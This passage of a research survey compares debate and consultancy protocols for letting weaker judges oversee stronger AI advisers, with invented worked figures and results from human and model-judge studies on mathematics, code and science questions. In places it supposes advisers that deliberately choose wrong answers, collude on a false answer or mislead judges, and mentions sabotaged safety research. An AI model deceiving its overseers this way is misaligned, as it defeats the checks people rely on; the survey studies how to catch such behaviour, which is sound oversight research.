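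### When the ranking reverses

Invented figures show how the ranking can depend on the adviser's accuracy. Assume that judges reach the following accuracies however often the adviser errs:

| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Open consultancy | 95% | 15% |
| Open debate | 85% | 45% |

If the adviser is right on a share *r* of the questions, average accuracy is:

consultancy = 0.95r + 0.15(1 − r)

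debate = 0.85r + 0.45(1 − r)

Consultancy and debate do equally well when r, the share of questions the adviser gets right, is 0.75. Consultancy scores 10 points higher than debate on questions the adviser gets right and 30 points lower on questions it gets wrong, so the adviser must be right at least three times as often as it is wrong for consultancy to do as well as debate.

| Adviser right | Open consultancy | Open debate | Leader |
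|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55.0% | 65.0% | Debate by 10.0 points |
| 71% | 71.8% | 73.4% | Debate by 1.6 points |
| 75% | 75.0% | 75.0% | Tie |
| 84% | 82.2% | 78.6% | Consultancy by 3.6 points |
| 88% | 85.4% | 80.2% | Consultancy by 5.2 points |

The 50% row corresponds to an assigned consultant. The ranking reverses in the 88% row, although under both protocols the judges are as good at assessing right and wrong answers as they were in the 50% row. Two experiments could therefore reach opposite conclusions about debate and consultancy just because one used a more accurate adviser. A ranking by average accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how often the adviser was wrong.

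In practice, the judges' accuracies would not stay fixed as the adviser changed. A better adviser still gets some questions wrong, and those mistakes may be the hardest to spot. Judges may also grow more trusting as they learn that the adviser is reliable. The crossover at 75% comes from invented figures, and the real one could be anywhere. At 71%, debate's calculated lead is under two points, far too small to detect on Kenton and colleagues' 128 image questions.

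### Human judges and a model that was right three times in four

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with people. They gave each of 192 participants four questions with two possible answers each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants could question an OpenAI model from 2023, which they knew was right most of the time. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was correct on exactly three of the four.

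Half the participants only talked to the model, which is close to open consultancy. The other half first read the model's argument for each answer, as in a one-round debate.

| | Accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 75% |
| People who talked to the model | 69% (65–73%) |
| People who read both arguments, then talked to the model | 73% (69–77%) |

Participants were right about 55% of the time before any help, so talking to the model was useful. But on average they would have done better by accepting its direct answer every time. Reading both arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but it made participants less inclined to move towards the model's answer, and they were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong (p < 0.001).

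Recchia and colleagues had not planned the comparison on wrong answers, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison with the same p-value would be. Each participant saw one question that the model had answered wrongly, and 72 of the 192 participants across both groups got it right. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation, so participants did not have to catch an error. The people who read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities overall. Still, the pattern resembles Kenton and colleagues' results, in which hearing both sides helped mainly when the adviser was wrong.

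### Average accuracy or accuracy on the adviser's errors

A protocol can score well on average accuracy without providing any oversight. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with OpenTrust, in which the adviser chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. With today's fairly truthful models, OpenTrust would score better than any protocol with a weak judge and a strong adviser. In the invented example, it would score 88% with the most accurate adviser, ahead of both consultancy and debate.

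Accuracy on the adviser's errors can't replace the average by itself, because a judge who rejected everything would score 100%. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose comparing the score an adviser gets for arguing for the true answer with the score it gets for arguing for the false one. They calculate the difference between the logarithms of the judge's probabilities:

agent score difference = log(belief in the true answer when the adviser argues for it) − log(belief in the false answer when the adviser argues for it)

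If a judge assigns a probability of 0.8 to a truthful adviser's answer and 0.6 to a lying adviser's, the difference between the natural logs of those probabilities is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust the difference is zero, because the adviser gets the maximum score whether or not it lies.

Comparing approval rates shows the same idea more simply. In the invented example, a consultant wins approval 95% of the time when it is right and 85% when it is wrong, a difference of 10 points. A debater wins 85% of the time when it is right and 55% when it is wrong, a difference of 30 points. Debate therefore gives the adviser a stronger reason to choose the right answer at every value of *r*, even where consultancy has the higher average.

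Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues ran a small trial of their measure on 100 easy school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the only judge. Debate had the largest difference between true and false answers. Consultancy did worse than a baseline that scored the adviser on its agreement with the judge's unaided opinion. The researchers described the trial as a demonstration.

For someone who only wants an answer to act on, the average may still be the better guide. With an adviser that is right 88% of the time, the invented rates produce these errors per 1,000 questions:

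| | Right choices rejected | Wrong choices accepted | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultancy | 44 | 102 | 146 |
| Open debate | 132 | 66 | 198 |

Compared with consultancy, debate avoids 36 wrong acceptances but adds 88 wrong rejections. Consultancy is therefore better unless accepting a wrong answer is more than about 2.4 times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

In training, accepting wrong answers may be worse than rejecting right ones. Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting wrong answers teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting right ones only withholds a reward. Kenton and colleagues likewise suggest that a weak judge's most important task is to notice when the stronger model is wrong. But they didn't measure how much more harm one error does than the other, and a judge that rejects too many good answers would also make training less effective.

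The average also depends on how truthful the adviser currently is. If an adviser began choosing wrong answers deliberately and was right only 20% of the time, judges would be right 31% of the time in consultancy and 53% in debate, using the invented rates. A judge who had learned to trust the adviser from its earlier record might do even worse. Roger anticipated part of this problem. A judge that always trusts the adviser gives it the maximum reward for every answer, so training can no longer improve the adviser. He therefore recommended that the judge in open consultancy score each argument as if the adviser's side had been assigned at random, even though the adviser chose it.

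## Mathematics and multi-step reasoning (2023–2026)

Roger's protocol and open debate both require a judge to notice when a stronger model has made a mistake. This should be easier in mathematics, because a written solution sets out its steps and one false step is enough to refute it. A debater who finds that step can point to it, and the judge can ignore the rest. This is close to the setting of the 2018 theory, since the judge sees the whole problem and the dispute narrows to a small part of it. But the judge must still decide whether the disputed step is false, and several experiments suggest that this is where debates on reasoning problems go wrong.

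### What is left for the judge to check

Jiang and colleagues give an example of the mechanism working. The puzzle is to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once, and the question asks which of five intermediate results is correct. GPT-4o-mini, answering alone, chose 6. In the debate, GPT-4o defended 6, which it got by adding the two threes, and suggested finishing with 3 × 7 + 3. Claude Sonnet 4 defended 3/7 and gave a complete solution:

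(3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24

In the fourth round, Claude pointed out that its opponent's sum leaves out one of the sevens. GPT-4o-mini repeated this objection in its reasoning and chose 3/7. It had failed to solve the puzzle, but it could count the numbers in a sum. (It also chose correctly after reading the two models' separate arguments, so the complete solution may have been enough without a rebuttal.)

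Suppose a judge assesses each step of a solution correctly with probability *s*, independently of the other steps. It then assesses all *k* steps correctly with probability s^k. If a debater's objection narrows the dispute to one step, the judge only has to assess that step correctly, which it does with probability *s*.

| Chance of assessing one step correctly (s) | All of 5 steps | All of 20 steps | One disputed step |
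|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 99% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | 95% |
| 0.80 | 33% | 1% | 80% |
| 0.50 | 3% | Almost 0% | 50% |

The model underestimates the unaided judge's accuracy, because a judge can misjudge a step and still reach the right verdict. But it suggests that debate should help most with long solutions whose individual steps the judge can check reliably. Debate can add little when the solution is short, and a judge who is guessing about each step will still be guessing after the debate. A dishonest debater can also attack a sound step, and the judge needs the same skill to reject a false objection as to accept a true one.

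### School mathematics with two answers

MATS and SPAR, two programmes that pair newcomers to AI safety research with mentors, supported a small follow-up to Kenton and colleagues' work on school mathematics. The experimenters generated 100 wrong answers, with proofs, to questions from GSM8K, so that each question had a right option and a wrong one. They used four judges (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) and seven debaters, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They prompted the models without training them, and each debater spoke once.

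Debate did not consistently beat the judge answering alone, and only slightly beat a consultant with a randomly assigned answer. This matches what Kenton and colleagues found on closed questions. However, the result is weak evidence against a small benefit, because with only 100 questions the margin of error could be about 10 points.

The format also gives debaters less to contribute than the simple model suggests. In Kenton and colleagues' version of the task, both options are worked solutions, so a judge answering alone can look for the first line where they differ without a debater's help. School problems are short too, and debaters had only one turn each, which gave them little chance to narrow a dispute.

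The experimenters also ranked the debaters by how often they won and found that judges were no more accurate with more persuasive debaters. This doesn't tell us much about whether better mathematicians make better debaters, because the rankings hardly followed ability. With GPT-4o as judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first and GPT-4o fifth of seven, and with either Llama judge, GPT-4o ranked last. The experimenters saw signs that judges favoured models like themselves. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first when it was the judge, and Llama 2 7B preferred the arguments of the larger Llama 2 13B.

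### Judges who heard the objection and missed it

Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about PrOntoQA logic puzzles in which the judge had reached the wrong answer. The judge's logic was at fault in 11, and the honest debater had argued poorly in the twelfth. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's case, but the judge had failed to use this information.

They did not print any of these debates, but an invented and simplified puzzle of the same kind shows how it can happen. The puzzle states four facts:

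1. Fae is a cat.
2. Every cat is a feline.
3. Every feline is a carnivore.
4. Every carnivore is not herbivorous.

The judge has to choose between two chains of reasoning:

| Step | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fae is a cat, so Fae is a feline. | Fae is a cat, so Fae is a feline. |
| 2 | Fae is a feline, so Fae is a carnivore. | Fae is a feline, so Fae is a carnivore. |
| 3 | Every carnivore is not herbivorous, so Fae is not herbivorous. | Every carnivore is not herbivorous, so Fae is herbivorous. |

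The debater for A points out that the chains differ only in step 3, where B concludes the opposite of what fact 4 implies. The debater for B replies that fact 4 means only that *not every* carnivore is herbivorous, so Fae could be one of the herbivorous ones.

This misreads fact 4, which in a puzzle like this means that no carnivore is herbivorous. But B would fail even on the misreading, because Fae need not be one of the carnivores that are herbivorous. A judge who overlooks both points may choose B, although the honest debater has already named the faulty step. Another round cannot narrow the dispute much further, because what remains is a small piece of logic that the judge has to do and does badly.

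In the real debates, the judge and both debaters were copies of the same model, so the honest debater could often identify a flaw that the judge failed to act on. This may be because the debaters reasoned privately before writing, while the judge gave its verdict immediately. But Kenton and colleagues found that letting judges reason first didn't improve their accuracy overall, so this can't be the whole explanation.

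The researchers also looked only at debates that the judge got wrong, so their figure of 11 in 12 shows where the failures came from but not how often the judge accepted a correct objection. Twelve transcripts from one model are a small basis for any general claim about judges.

### Competition mathematics

By 2026, researchers could test debate on much harder problems. Elasky and colleagues at first left mathematics out of their paper on code and grid puzzles because of their pilot debates. In one, about sharing sweets among 25 students, the proposer answered 300, which differed from the official answer. The critic checked the arithmetic and agreed, without questioning how the proposer had interpreted the problem. In another, the proposer's final number was right but depended on an unproved claim that a sequence falling in equal steps was the extreme case, and the critic accepted that claim.

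A benchmark that grades only the final number would count the judge's approval of the second solution as a success, even though nobody had checked the crucial step. Experiments on such benchmarks therefore measure whether a judge can tell right answers from wrong ones, which is easier than telling good reasoning from bad.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added mathematics after all in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (June 2026). They used three sets of hard competition problems, improved the official answers in one set, and rejected other datasets whose answers were unreliable. They kept the proposer and critic, and the judge again labelled each solution right or wrong.

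They scored judges by macro-F1. For each label, F1 combines precision (how many of the solutions given the label deserve it) and recall (how many of the solutions that deserve the label get it):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "right" and "wrong". If 70% of solutions are right, a judge that approves everything is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.41, because it never identifies a wrong solution.

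| Adviser and judge | Problems | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 738 | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 721 | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 745 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helped the first two pairings, and it did beat consultancy in both. But compared with showing the judge only the solution, full debate gained about five points with the stronger Qwen pairing, made no difference with gpt-oss and lost five points with the weaker Qwen pairing. Margins of error on similar comparisons with code problems were two to four points, so the five-point differences are probably real, but they only slightly exceed those margins.

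Most of debate's lead over consultancy therefore comes from the harm consultancy does. Letting the proposer defend its solution lowered the judge's score by 7 to 11 points. Elasky and colleagues read transcripts and found that judges wrongly agreed with a consultant far more often than after a debate or after seeing only the solution.

Debate's lead also depends heavily on the measure. For the stronger Qwen pairing, debate beat consultancy by 15.5 points of macro-F1 but only 2.5 points of plain accuracy. One reader objected that macro-F1 favours a judge whose verdicts are evenly split. If half the solutions are right, a judge that approves 50% of them at random scores 0.50 and one that approves 90% at random scores about 0.40, although they would both be right half the time on average.

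Elasky and colleagues replied with Youden's J, the share of right solutions the judge approves minus the share of wrong ones it approves. This is zero for any judge that guesses, however often it approves. On this measure, debate still beat consultancy by about 12 points in both of the first two pairings. The objection therefore doesn't explain debate's lead, but it does show why a gain in macro-F1 should not be read as a gain in accuracy.

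### Letting the advisers settle the dispute

Jiang and colleagues responded differently to judges' difficulty with expert arguments. In their protocol, disagreement resolution, the two advisers first try to resolve their disagreement themselves. Each reads the other's argument, lists the points on which they conflict and says which adviser has the better case on each. It then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The aim is to find the crux, the premise or step that the disagreement depends on. The exchange stops when the advisers agree or after five turns, and then the judge decides.

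They tested this on 620 multiple-choice questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA (which covers 285 graduate-level disciplines) and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. These datasets include mathematical questions, like the puzzle about 24, but none is devoted to mathematics. On every question, exactly one of the two advisers started with the right answer. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and the small open model Gemma 3 4B.

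| Average accuracy | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 advising | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking advising | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better adviser's own first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

In double consultancy, the judge reads five turns of argument from each adviser, but neither adviser sees what the other has written.

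Debate beat the naive judge in all 12 combinations of dataset, judge and advisers. But it scored below 50% in seven of them and below double consultancy in eight. Once the options are down to two, 50% is a fairer baseline than the naive judge. Some judges may have picked an option that neither debater defended, which would also lower debate's score.

Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a sample in which each adviser was right about half the time. Averaged over the 12 combinations, debate scored about 42% and disagreement resolution 59%. The original result therefore wasn't due to one adviser being stronger. Debate also looks worse on this sample, because its judges scored lower than they would have by choosing between the two answers at random.

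Their theory assumes that a judge with no ability would choose at random, and that accuracy rises from there as the judge improves. If *q* is the chance that the judge picks the right answer from two that the advisers still dispute, then approximately:

debate accuracy = q

resolution accuracy = P(both advisers end with the right answer) + P(they still disagree) × q

The low debate scores suggest that *q* can start below 0.5, because a weak judge may find the wrong argument more convincing. This hardly matters in disagreement resolution. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, so even raising *q* from 0.5 to 1 would add at most two points.

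In 605 of 607 cases, GPT-4o-mini accepted the answer the advisers agreed on. The advisers were in effect deciding nearly all of these cases, and the judge behaved much like the adviser-trusting judge in OpenTrust. The advisers could also agree on a wrong answer. On Humanity's Last Exam with GPT-4o and Claude, disagreement resolution scored about 38%, against 57% for double consultancy. In the puzzle about 24, the two advisers swapped answers on the first turn, swapped back on the second and agreed on the right answer only on the third.

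Jiang and colleagues assume that advisers follow instructions and reason reliably, and they say that dishonest advisers could defeat both protocols. Under that assumption, disagreement resolution is a good way to get a better answer from two models that disagree. But its overall accuracy was slightly lower than that of the better adviser's first answers, and a developer might be able to identify the better adviser from other tests. A judge that accepts almost every agreement would offer little protection against two advisers that deliberately agreed on a false answer.

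### When pointing at the error is enough

Jiang and colleagues also compared three judges on questions argued by GPT-4o and Claude. With the weakest judge, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points on average. With the two stronger judges, debate was ahead by 3.7 and 2.8 points. These gaps are small and come from one pair of advisers, but they fit the idea that a judge needs some skill to benefit from hearing an objection.

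The judges that gained nothing from debate in Elasky and colleagues' experiments lacked this skill. They tended to summarise the critic's argument without checking it, and when they did check, they made elementary arithmetic mistakes. More capable judges may also have deferred to the critic. For the stronger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Deference may not explain the whole drop, because critics are more likely to be wrong on hard questions. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of debate's benefit comes from judges adopting the verdict of a better-informed critic.

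If so, a correct verdict after a debate does not show that the judge understood the objection. Pointing at an error is enough when the judge can confirm it with an operation it performs reliably, such as counting the sevens in a sum. But in the dispute over the sweets, deciding what the question meant was itself a hard part of the problem. The claim about the sequence needed a proof, and a judge who could supply one might not have needed the critic. In the 2018 theory, the debaters keep dividing such a step until the judge can check a piece of it. None of these protocols required them to do that, and in the logic puzzles the judge sometimes failed on steps that were already very small.

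## Code and logic problems the judge can see in full (2026)

In the mathematics debates, a final number could be correct even though nobody had checked one of the steps behind it. This is less of a concern with programming problems and grid puzzles, because a set of tests or an exact target grid grades the whole answer. Elasky and colleagues used both in the experiments they published in May 2026, before they added mathematics. Their judges saw everything the advisers saw, as on the closed questions of 2024, where debate had helped judges little or not at all. But in the 2026 experiments, debate clearly beat consultancy in three of five pairings of adviser and judge, and made no detectable difference in the other two. Elasky and colleagues also proposed a rule for predicting which pairings will benefit from debate.

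### Finding problems with reliable answers

The programming problems came from CodeContests+, a collection of competition problems with extra tests written by a language model. Elasky and colleagues drew 1,000 and kept 976. The puzzles were the 120 in the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set. Each shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right.

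Elasky and colleagues had dropped other benchmarks because models had nearly mastered them or because the official answers were unreliable. Debate had done very badly in an earlier trial on one of these, BigCodeBench, where judges approved 90% of wrong programs after a debate and 30% when they saw only the program. The researchers blamed faulty tests. One task asks for a series of dates with both endpoints included, which gives ten entries for 1 to 10 January, but its test passes only programs that return nine. A judge that approves a sensible program for this task is therefore marked wrong. An automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks, which makes the explanation plausible. The researchers repaired the benchmark but left it out of the main experiment.

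### A critic that may agree

A critic said whether it agreed with a proposer's solution, and the judge labelled that solution right or wrong. Elasky and colleagues later used the same format for mathematics. The proposer and critic were copies of the same model, and they exchanged two rounds of simultaneous speeches after the critic's opening statement. In consultancy, only the proposer spoke, defending its own solution, so this is open consultancy. In two shorter conditions, the judge saw either the solution alone or the solution and the critic's opening statement.

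The critic did not have to object to the solution. The prompts describe a "collaborative" review in which both advisers can win if the solution is right and the critic says so. A commenter on Elasky and colleagues' forum post about the work, who had run earlier debate experiments, objected that this sounded more like a grader with extra scaffolding than like adversarial debate, the version that oversight research most needs to test. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their format is not adversarial and said they hoped to train models under both kinds of rules. Their results so far concern critics that try to be right, and provide little evidence about critics that try to mislead the judge.

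### Three gains and two blanks

The scores are macro-F1, as in the mathematics experiments, and the last column gives debate's lead over consultancy in points.

| Adviser and judge | Problems | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate | Lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
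| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

The last two results do not rule out a small benefit from debate. Elasky and colleagues calculate that the experiment would probably have detected a gain of about 3 points for gpt-oss and 5 for the weaker Qwen pairing, but could easily have missed a smaller one.

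Macro-F1 gives right and wrong solutions equal weight, however many there are of each, so it can make a gain look larger than plain accuracy does. For the stronger Qwen pairing, the published error rates and the proposer's solve rate of 73.7% imply roughly these verdicts per 1,000 problems:

| | Right, approved | Right, rejected | Wrong, approved | Wrong, rejected | F1 for "right" | F1 for "wrong" | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
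|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 702 | 35 | 160 | 103 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 80.5% |
| Debate | 703 | 34 | 87 | 176 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 87.9% |

Almost all the difference came from 73 wrong programs that the judge approved after hearing the consultant but rejected after a debate. Wrong solutions were rare, and these made up a large share of them, so the F1 score for "wrong" rose by 23 points while accuracy rose by 7 to 8 points. On the puzzles, debate led by about 11 points in accuracy for both pairings.

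Debate also outperformed giving the judge the solution alone, which is the closest thing in this experiment to direct answering. The critic's opening raised macro-F1 over that baseline by 18.5 points for the stronger Qwen pairing, 17.7 for Gemini and 14.0 for Opus, and all three gains were statistically significant. The 2018 theory had led people to expect this result when the judge sees everything but is less able than the debaters, though Kenton and colleagues had not found it on their closed questions. Part of the reason may be that their format forced one debater to defend a wrong answer on every question, while this critic could agree. The models here are also about two years newer, and nobody has run the old format with them.

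Which errors debate removed depended on the judge. Compared with consultancy, debate cut wrong approvals in all three successful pairings, by 7 to 10 per 100 problems, with little change in wrong rejections. But when Opus 4.5 judged from the solution alone, it rejected correct answers on 21% of all puzzles. The critic's opening reduced this to under 1%, while wrong approvals rose slightly, from 16% to 19%. For this judge, the critic mostly helped by confirming correct answers that the judge could not have found itself.

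### The critic's first statement was enough

The rebuttals had no measurable benefit. In the three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without them on 94% to 99% of problems. In the weaker Qwen pairing, they changed 104 rejections to approvals and 28 approvals to rejections, but macro-F1 did not improve. For the stronger Qwen pairing, a verdict cost about two cents with the opening alone and six cents with the full debate, excluding the cost of the solution. As in earlier experiments, the rules did not make the advisers narrow their dispute from round to round.

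A second opinion on the solution, with reasons, helped the judge. Neither explanation for debate's success on QuALITY fits this result very well, because the advisers had no hidden text to draw evidence from, and the exchange in which each side tests the other's claims could have been left out.

Adding a second consultant did not substitute for debate. Elasky and colleagues had two consultants each write and defend a solution without seeing the other's, and the judge labeled both. Macro-F1 was 2.1 points higher than with one consultant for the stronger Qwen pairing (p = 0.24) and 5.6 points lower for the weaker one (p = 0.003). Even with two consultants, the stronger pairing scored more than 11 points below debate. Elasky and colleagues call the trial preliminary and have not repeated it on the puzzles.

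### A different prompt and a stronger judge

The 14-point gain on code depends a good deal on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to work through an example itself, to treat the proposer's defence as biased, and to name a specific failing input before rejecting a program. Elasky and colleagues noticed that the judge sometimes invented bugs under these instructions. In one case it rejected a correct program, which the critic had also approved, for supposedly writing to position −1 of a list, even though the line just above the supposed bug prevents this.

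They removed the instructions and reran the judge on the same transcripts. They also replaced the judge with Qwen3.5-122B, which was already the proposer and critic.

| Judge and prompt | Solution only | Consultancy | Full debate | Debate's lead over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | +7.3 |
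| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.837 | +3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.839 | +1.9 (p = 0.12) |

Debate scores barely change across the four rows. The lead shrinks because the judge's score without a critic rises, and Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for this pairing. With gpt-oss, the simpler prompt lowered the score in every condition, partly because the judge more often produced verdicts that the software could not read. They did not try the simpler prompt on the puzzles, so the gains of 14.0 and 15.7 points there may be inflated in the same way.

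### The proposed condition

Elasky and colleagues argue that debate helps when the critic gives the judge a "usable advantage". This requires two things. First, the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is with the solution alone. Second, the judge must treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. If the judge only summarises the objection, even a good one may not help.

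All the advisers were better at checking solutions than at writing them. They solved 60% to 74% of the problems and classified 76% to 91% of solutions correctly. This was also true in the two pairings where debate failed, so being better at checking can't explain why debate failed only in those two.

To measure the second part, Elasky and colleagues had a Claude Opus model read samples of transcripts and record whether the judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the program or constructing a counterexample. The rates below cover only correct verdicts. The gap is the critic's macro-F1 minus the judge's macro-F1 when it sees only the solution. Elasky and colleagues published the gap for the last pairing, and the others can be calculated from their counts of the critics' verdicts.

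| Adviser and judge | Critic's macro-F1 | Gap between critic and judge | Gain from critic's opening | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.856 | +19.5 | +18.5 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.898 | +17.9 | +17.7 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.741 | +12.0 | +14.0 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.731 | −5.8 | −1.6 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
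| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.735 | +0.7 | +2.3 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

A problem about trees shows both parts working. The program has to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*, where a node's subtree consists of the node and everything below it. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program refused only totals below *n*. The judge alone reran the examples from the problem statement and approved it. In the debate, the critic argued from the minimum total. The judge then tried n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the program built a tree with a total of 5, and rejected it. (The critic had itself accepted n = 2 and s = 2 in its opening, which is just as impossible.)

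In a gpt-oss debate, by contrast, the program printed 4 instead of 1 for an input of 0, and the critic pointed to that input. The judge drew up a table of checks in which the program had a special rule for 0, which it does not have, and approved the program with a stated confidence of 99%.

### How well the explanation holds up

With only five pairings, the condition could fit the results by chance. There are ten ways to pick three pairings from five, so a property unrelated to debate would still single out the three successes one time in ten, and Elasky and colleagues had already tried and discarded one property. They call their condition a hypothesis for this reason. The comparison between pairings also cannot show that both parts of the condition matter, because no pairing combines a better critic with a judge that doesn't check, or a careful judge with a critic no better than itself.

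The reruns with a different prompt and judge separately support the first part. They kept the critic's verdicts fixed and improved the judge, and debate's advantage shrank as the gap between critic and judge narrowed.

The second has less support. In the three successful pairings, the gain from the critic's opening is close to the gap between the judge's and critic's scores, so the judge ended up with about the critic's score. A judge that simply copied the critic's verdict would do the same. One that checked well should catch some of the critic's mistakes and score higher, but only Opus 4.5 did, by two or three points on 119 puzzles. Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges mostly adopted the critic's verdict, which is hard to reconcile with checking rates near 100%. A judge may trace a program superficially and still accept the critic's verdict. The rates also come from a single model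 reviewer whose labels nobody compared with a person's, and on the code problems each has a margin of error of 10 to 13 points.

The gpt-oss results don't fit the second part well either. When only the critic's opening was added, the judge's checking fell from 67% to 16%, yet its score hardly changed. Elasky and colleagues say that the critic and judge were about equally good here, but by their counts the critic scored nearly six points lower. A judge that accepted the critic's answers would have lost most of those points, but this one lost about two. In the example about the input of 0, the judge overruled a critic that was right.

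According to the forum account, debate helps once the judge is capable enough, and Elasky and colleagues wrote in an earlier version that the habit of checking tended to emerge as models improved. The code results fit this threshold if capability means solving the problems unaided. The three judges solved 65.2%, 59.0% and 52.0%, and only the first gained from debate. The results do not fit if capability means classifying solutions, because gpt-oss-20B was the best of the three at that and gained nothing from debate. The threshold must also vary by subject, since debate did beat consultancy in mathematics with the same gpt-oss pairing.

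A better judge should make debate more useful if the judge's ability is the limiting factor, but less useful if the benefit depends on how much stronger the critic is than the judge. Debate became less useful when Qwen3.5-122B was the judge, as the second explanation predicts. Both explanations could still be true, with the benefit rising as the judge becomes able to use criticism and falling as criticism becomes unnecessary.

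Giving gpt-oss-20B a much better critic from another model family would help show whether the critic or the judge was the problem, because its score would rise if the critic was at fault but not if the judge was. In every pairing so far, the judge and critic come from the same family, so they may also share blind spots. Elasky and colleagues said in June that they would run tests across families.

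They suggest that developers measure the critic and the judge on a small labelled sample and use debate only where the critic does better. This requires problems with known answers, which are hard to find in the areas where developers most want to use debate, such as judging research proposals. The researchers did not test debate on such work, but Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) found in *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* that debate gave little or no benefit over a lone judge in detecting sabotaged AI safety research.

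## When advice leaves the judge worse off (2025–2026)

In the code experiments, the pairings that didn't benefit from debate weren't hurt much by it either. Questions of fact carry more risk, because the judge may already know the answer and an adviser can talk the judge out of it. Three recent studies recorded human judges' answers before and after the advice, and one of them also had language models judge the same debates.

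### Unfamiliar science, judged by people and by models

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of opposing statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as exascale computing and mirror-image molecules. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one is that the government paid for exploratory research and then decided that such flights were not viable. The researchers did not have experts check the statements.

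Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds, with at most 100 words a turn. In consultancy, one copy defended whichever statement the researchers assigned it. The advisers had no source text, so their only advantages were their knowledge and their skill at arguing.

Of the study's 507 human participants, only 92 judged an ordinary debate and 80 questioned a consultant. The others took part in variants such as group discussion. Before choosing between the two statements, participants gave their general view of the topic, such as whether they believed anyone had ever built a working supersonic aircraft. The researchers sorted people by these existing beliefs and, where one view was too common, randomly removed some of the people who held it, so that about half of the debate judges started with a false view.

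Carro and colleagues reported how many judges changed their answers in each direction, which is enough to calculate the correction and loss rates. In the table, "ratio" is the correction rate divided by the loss rate, and "ratio needed" is its break-even value.

| Judge and protocol | Right before | Correction rate | Loss rate | Ratio | Ratio needed | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 35.2% (19 of 54) | 10.5% (4 of 38) | 3.3 | 0.7 | 57.6% |
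| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 41.0% (16 of 39) | 43.9% (18 of 41) | 0.9 | 1.1 | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 43.3% (13 of 30) | 1.2% (2 of 168) | 36 | 5.6 | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 42.9% (6 of 14) | 0% (0 of 184) | No losses | 13.1 | 96.0% |
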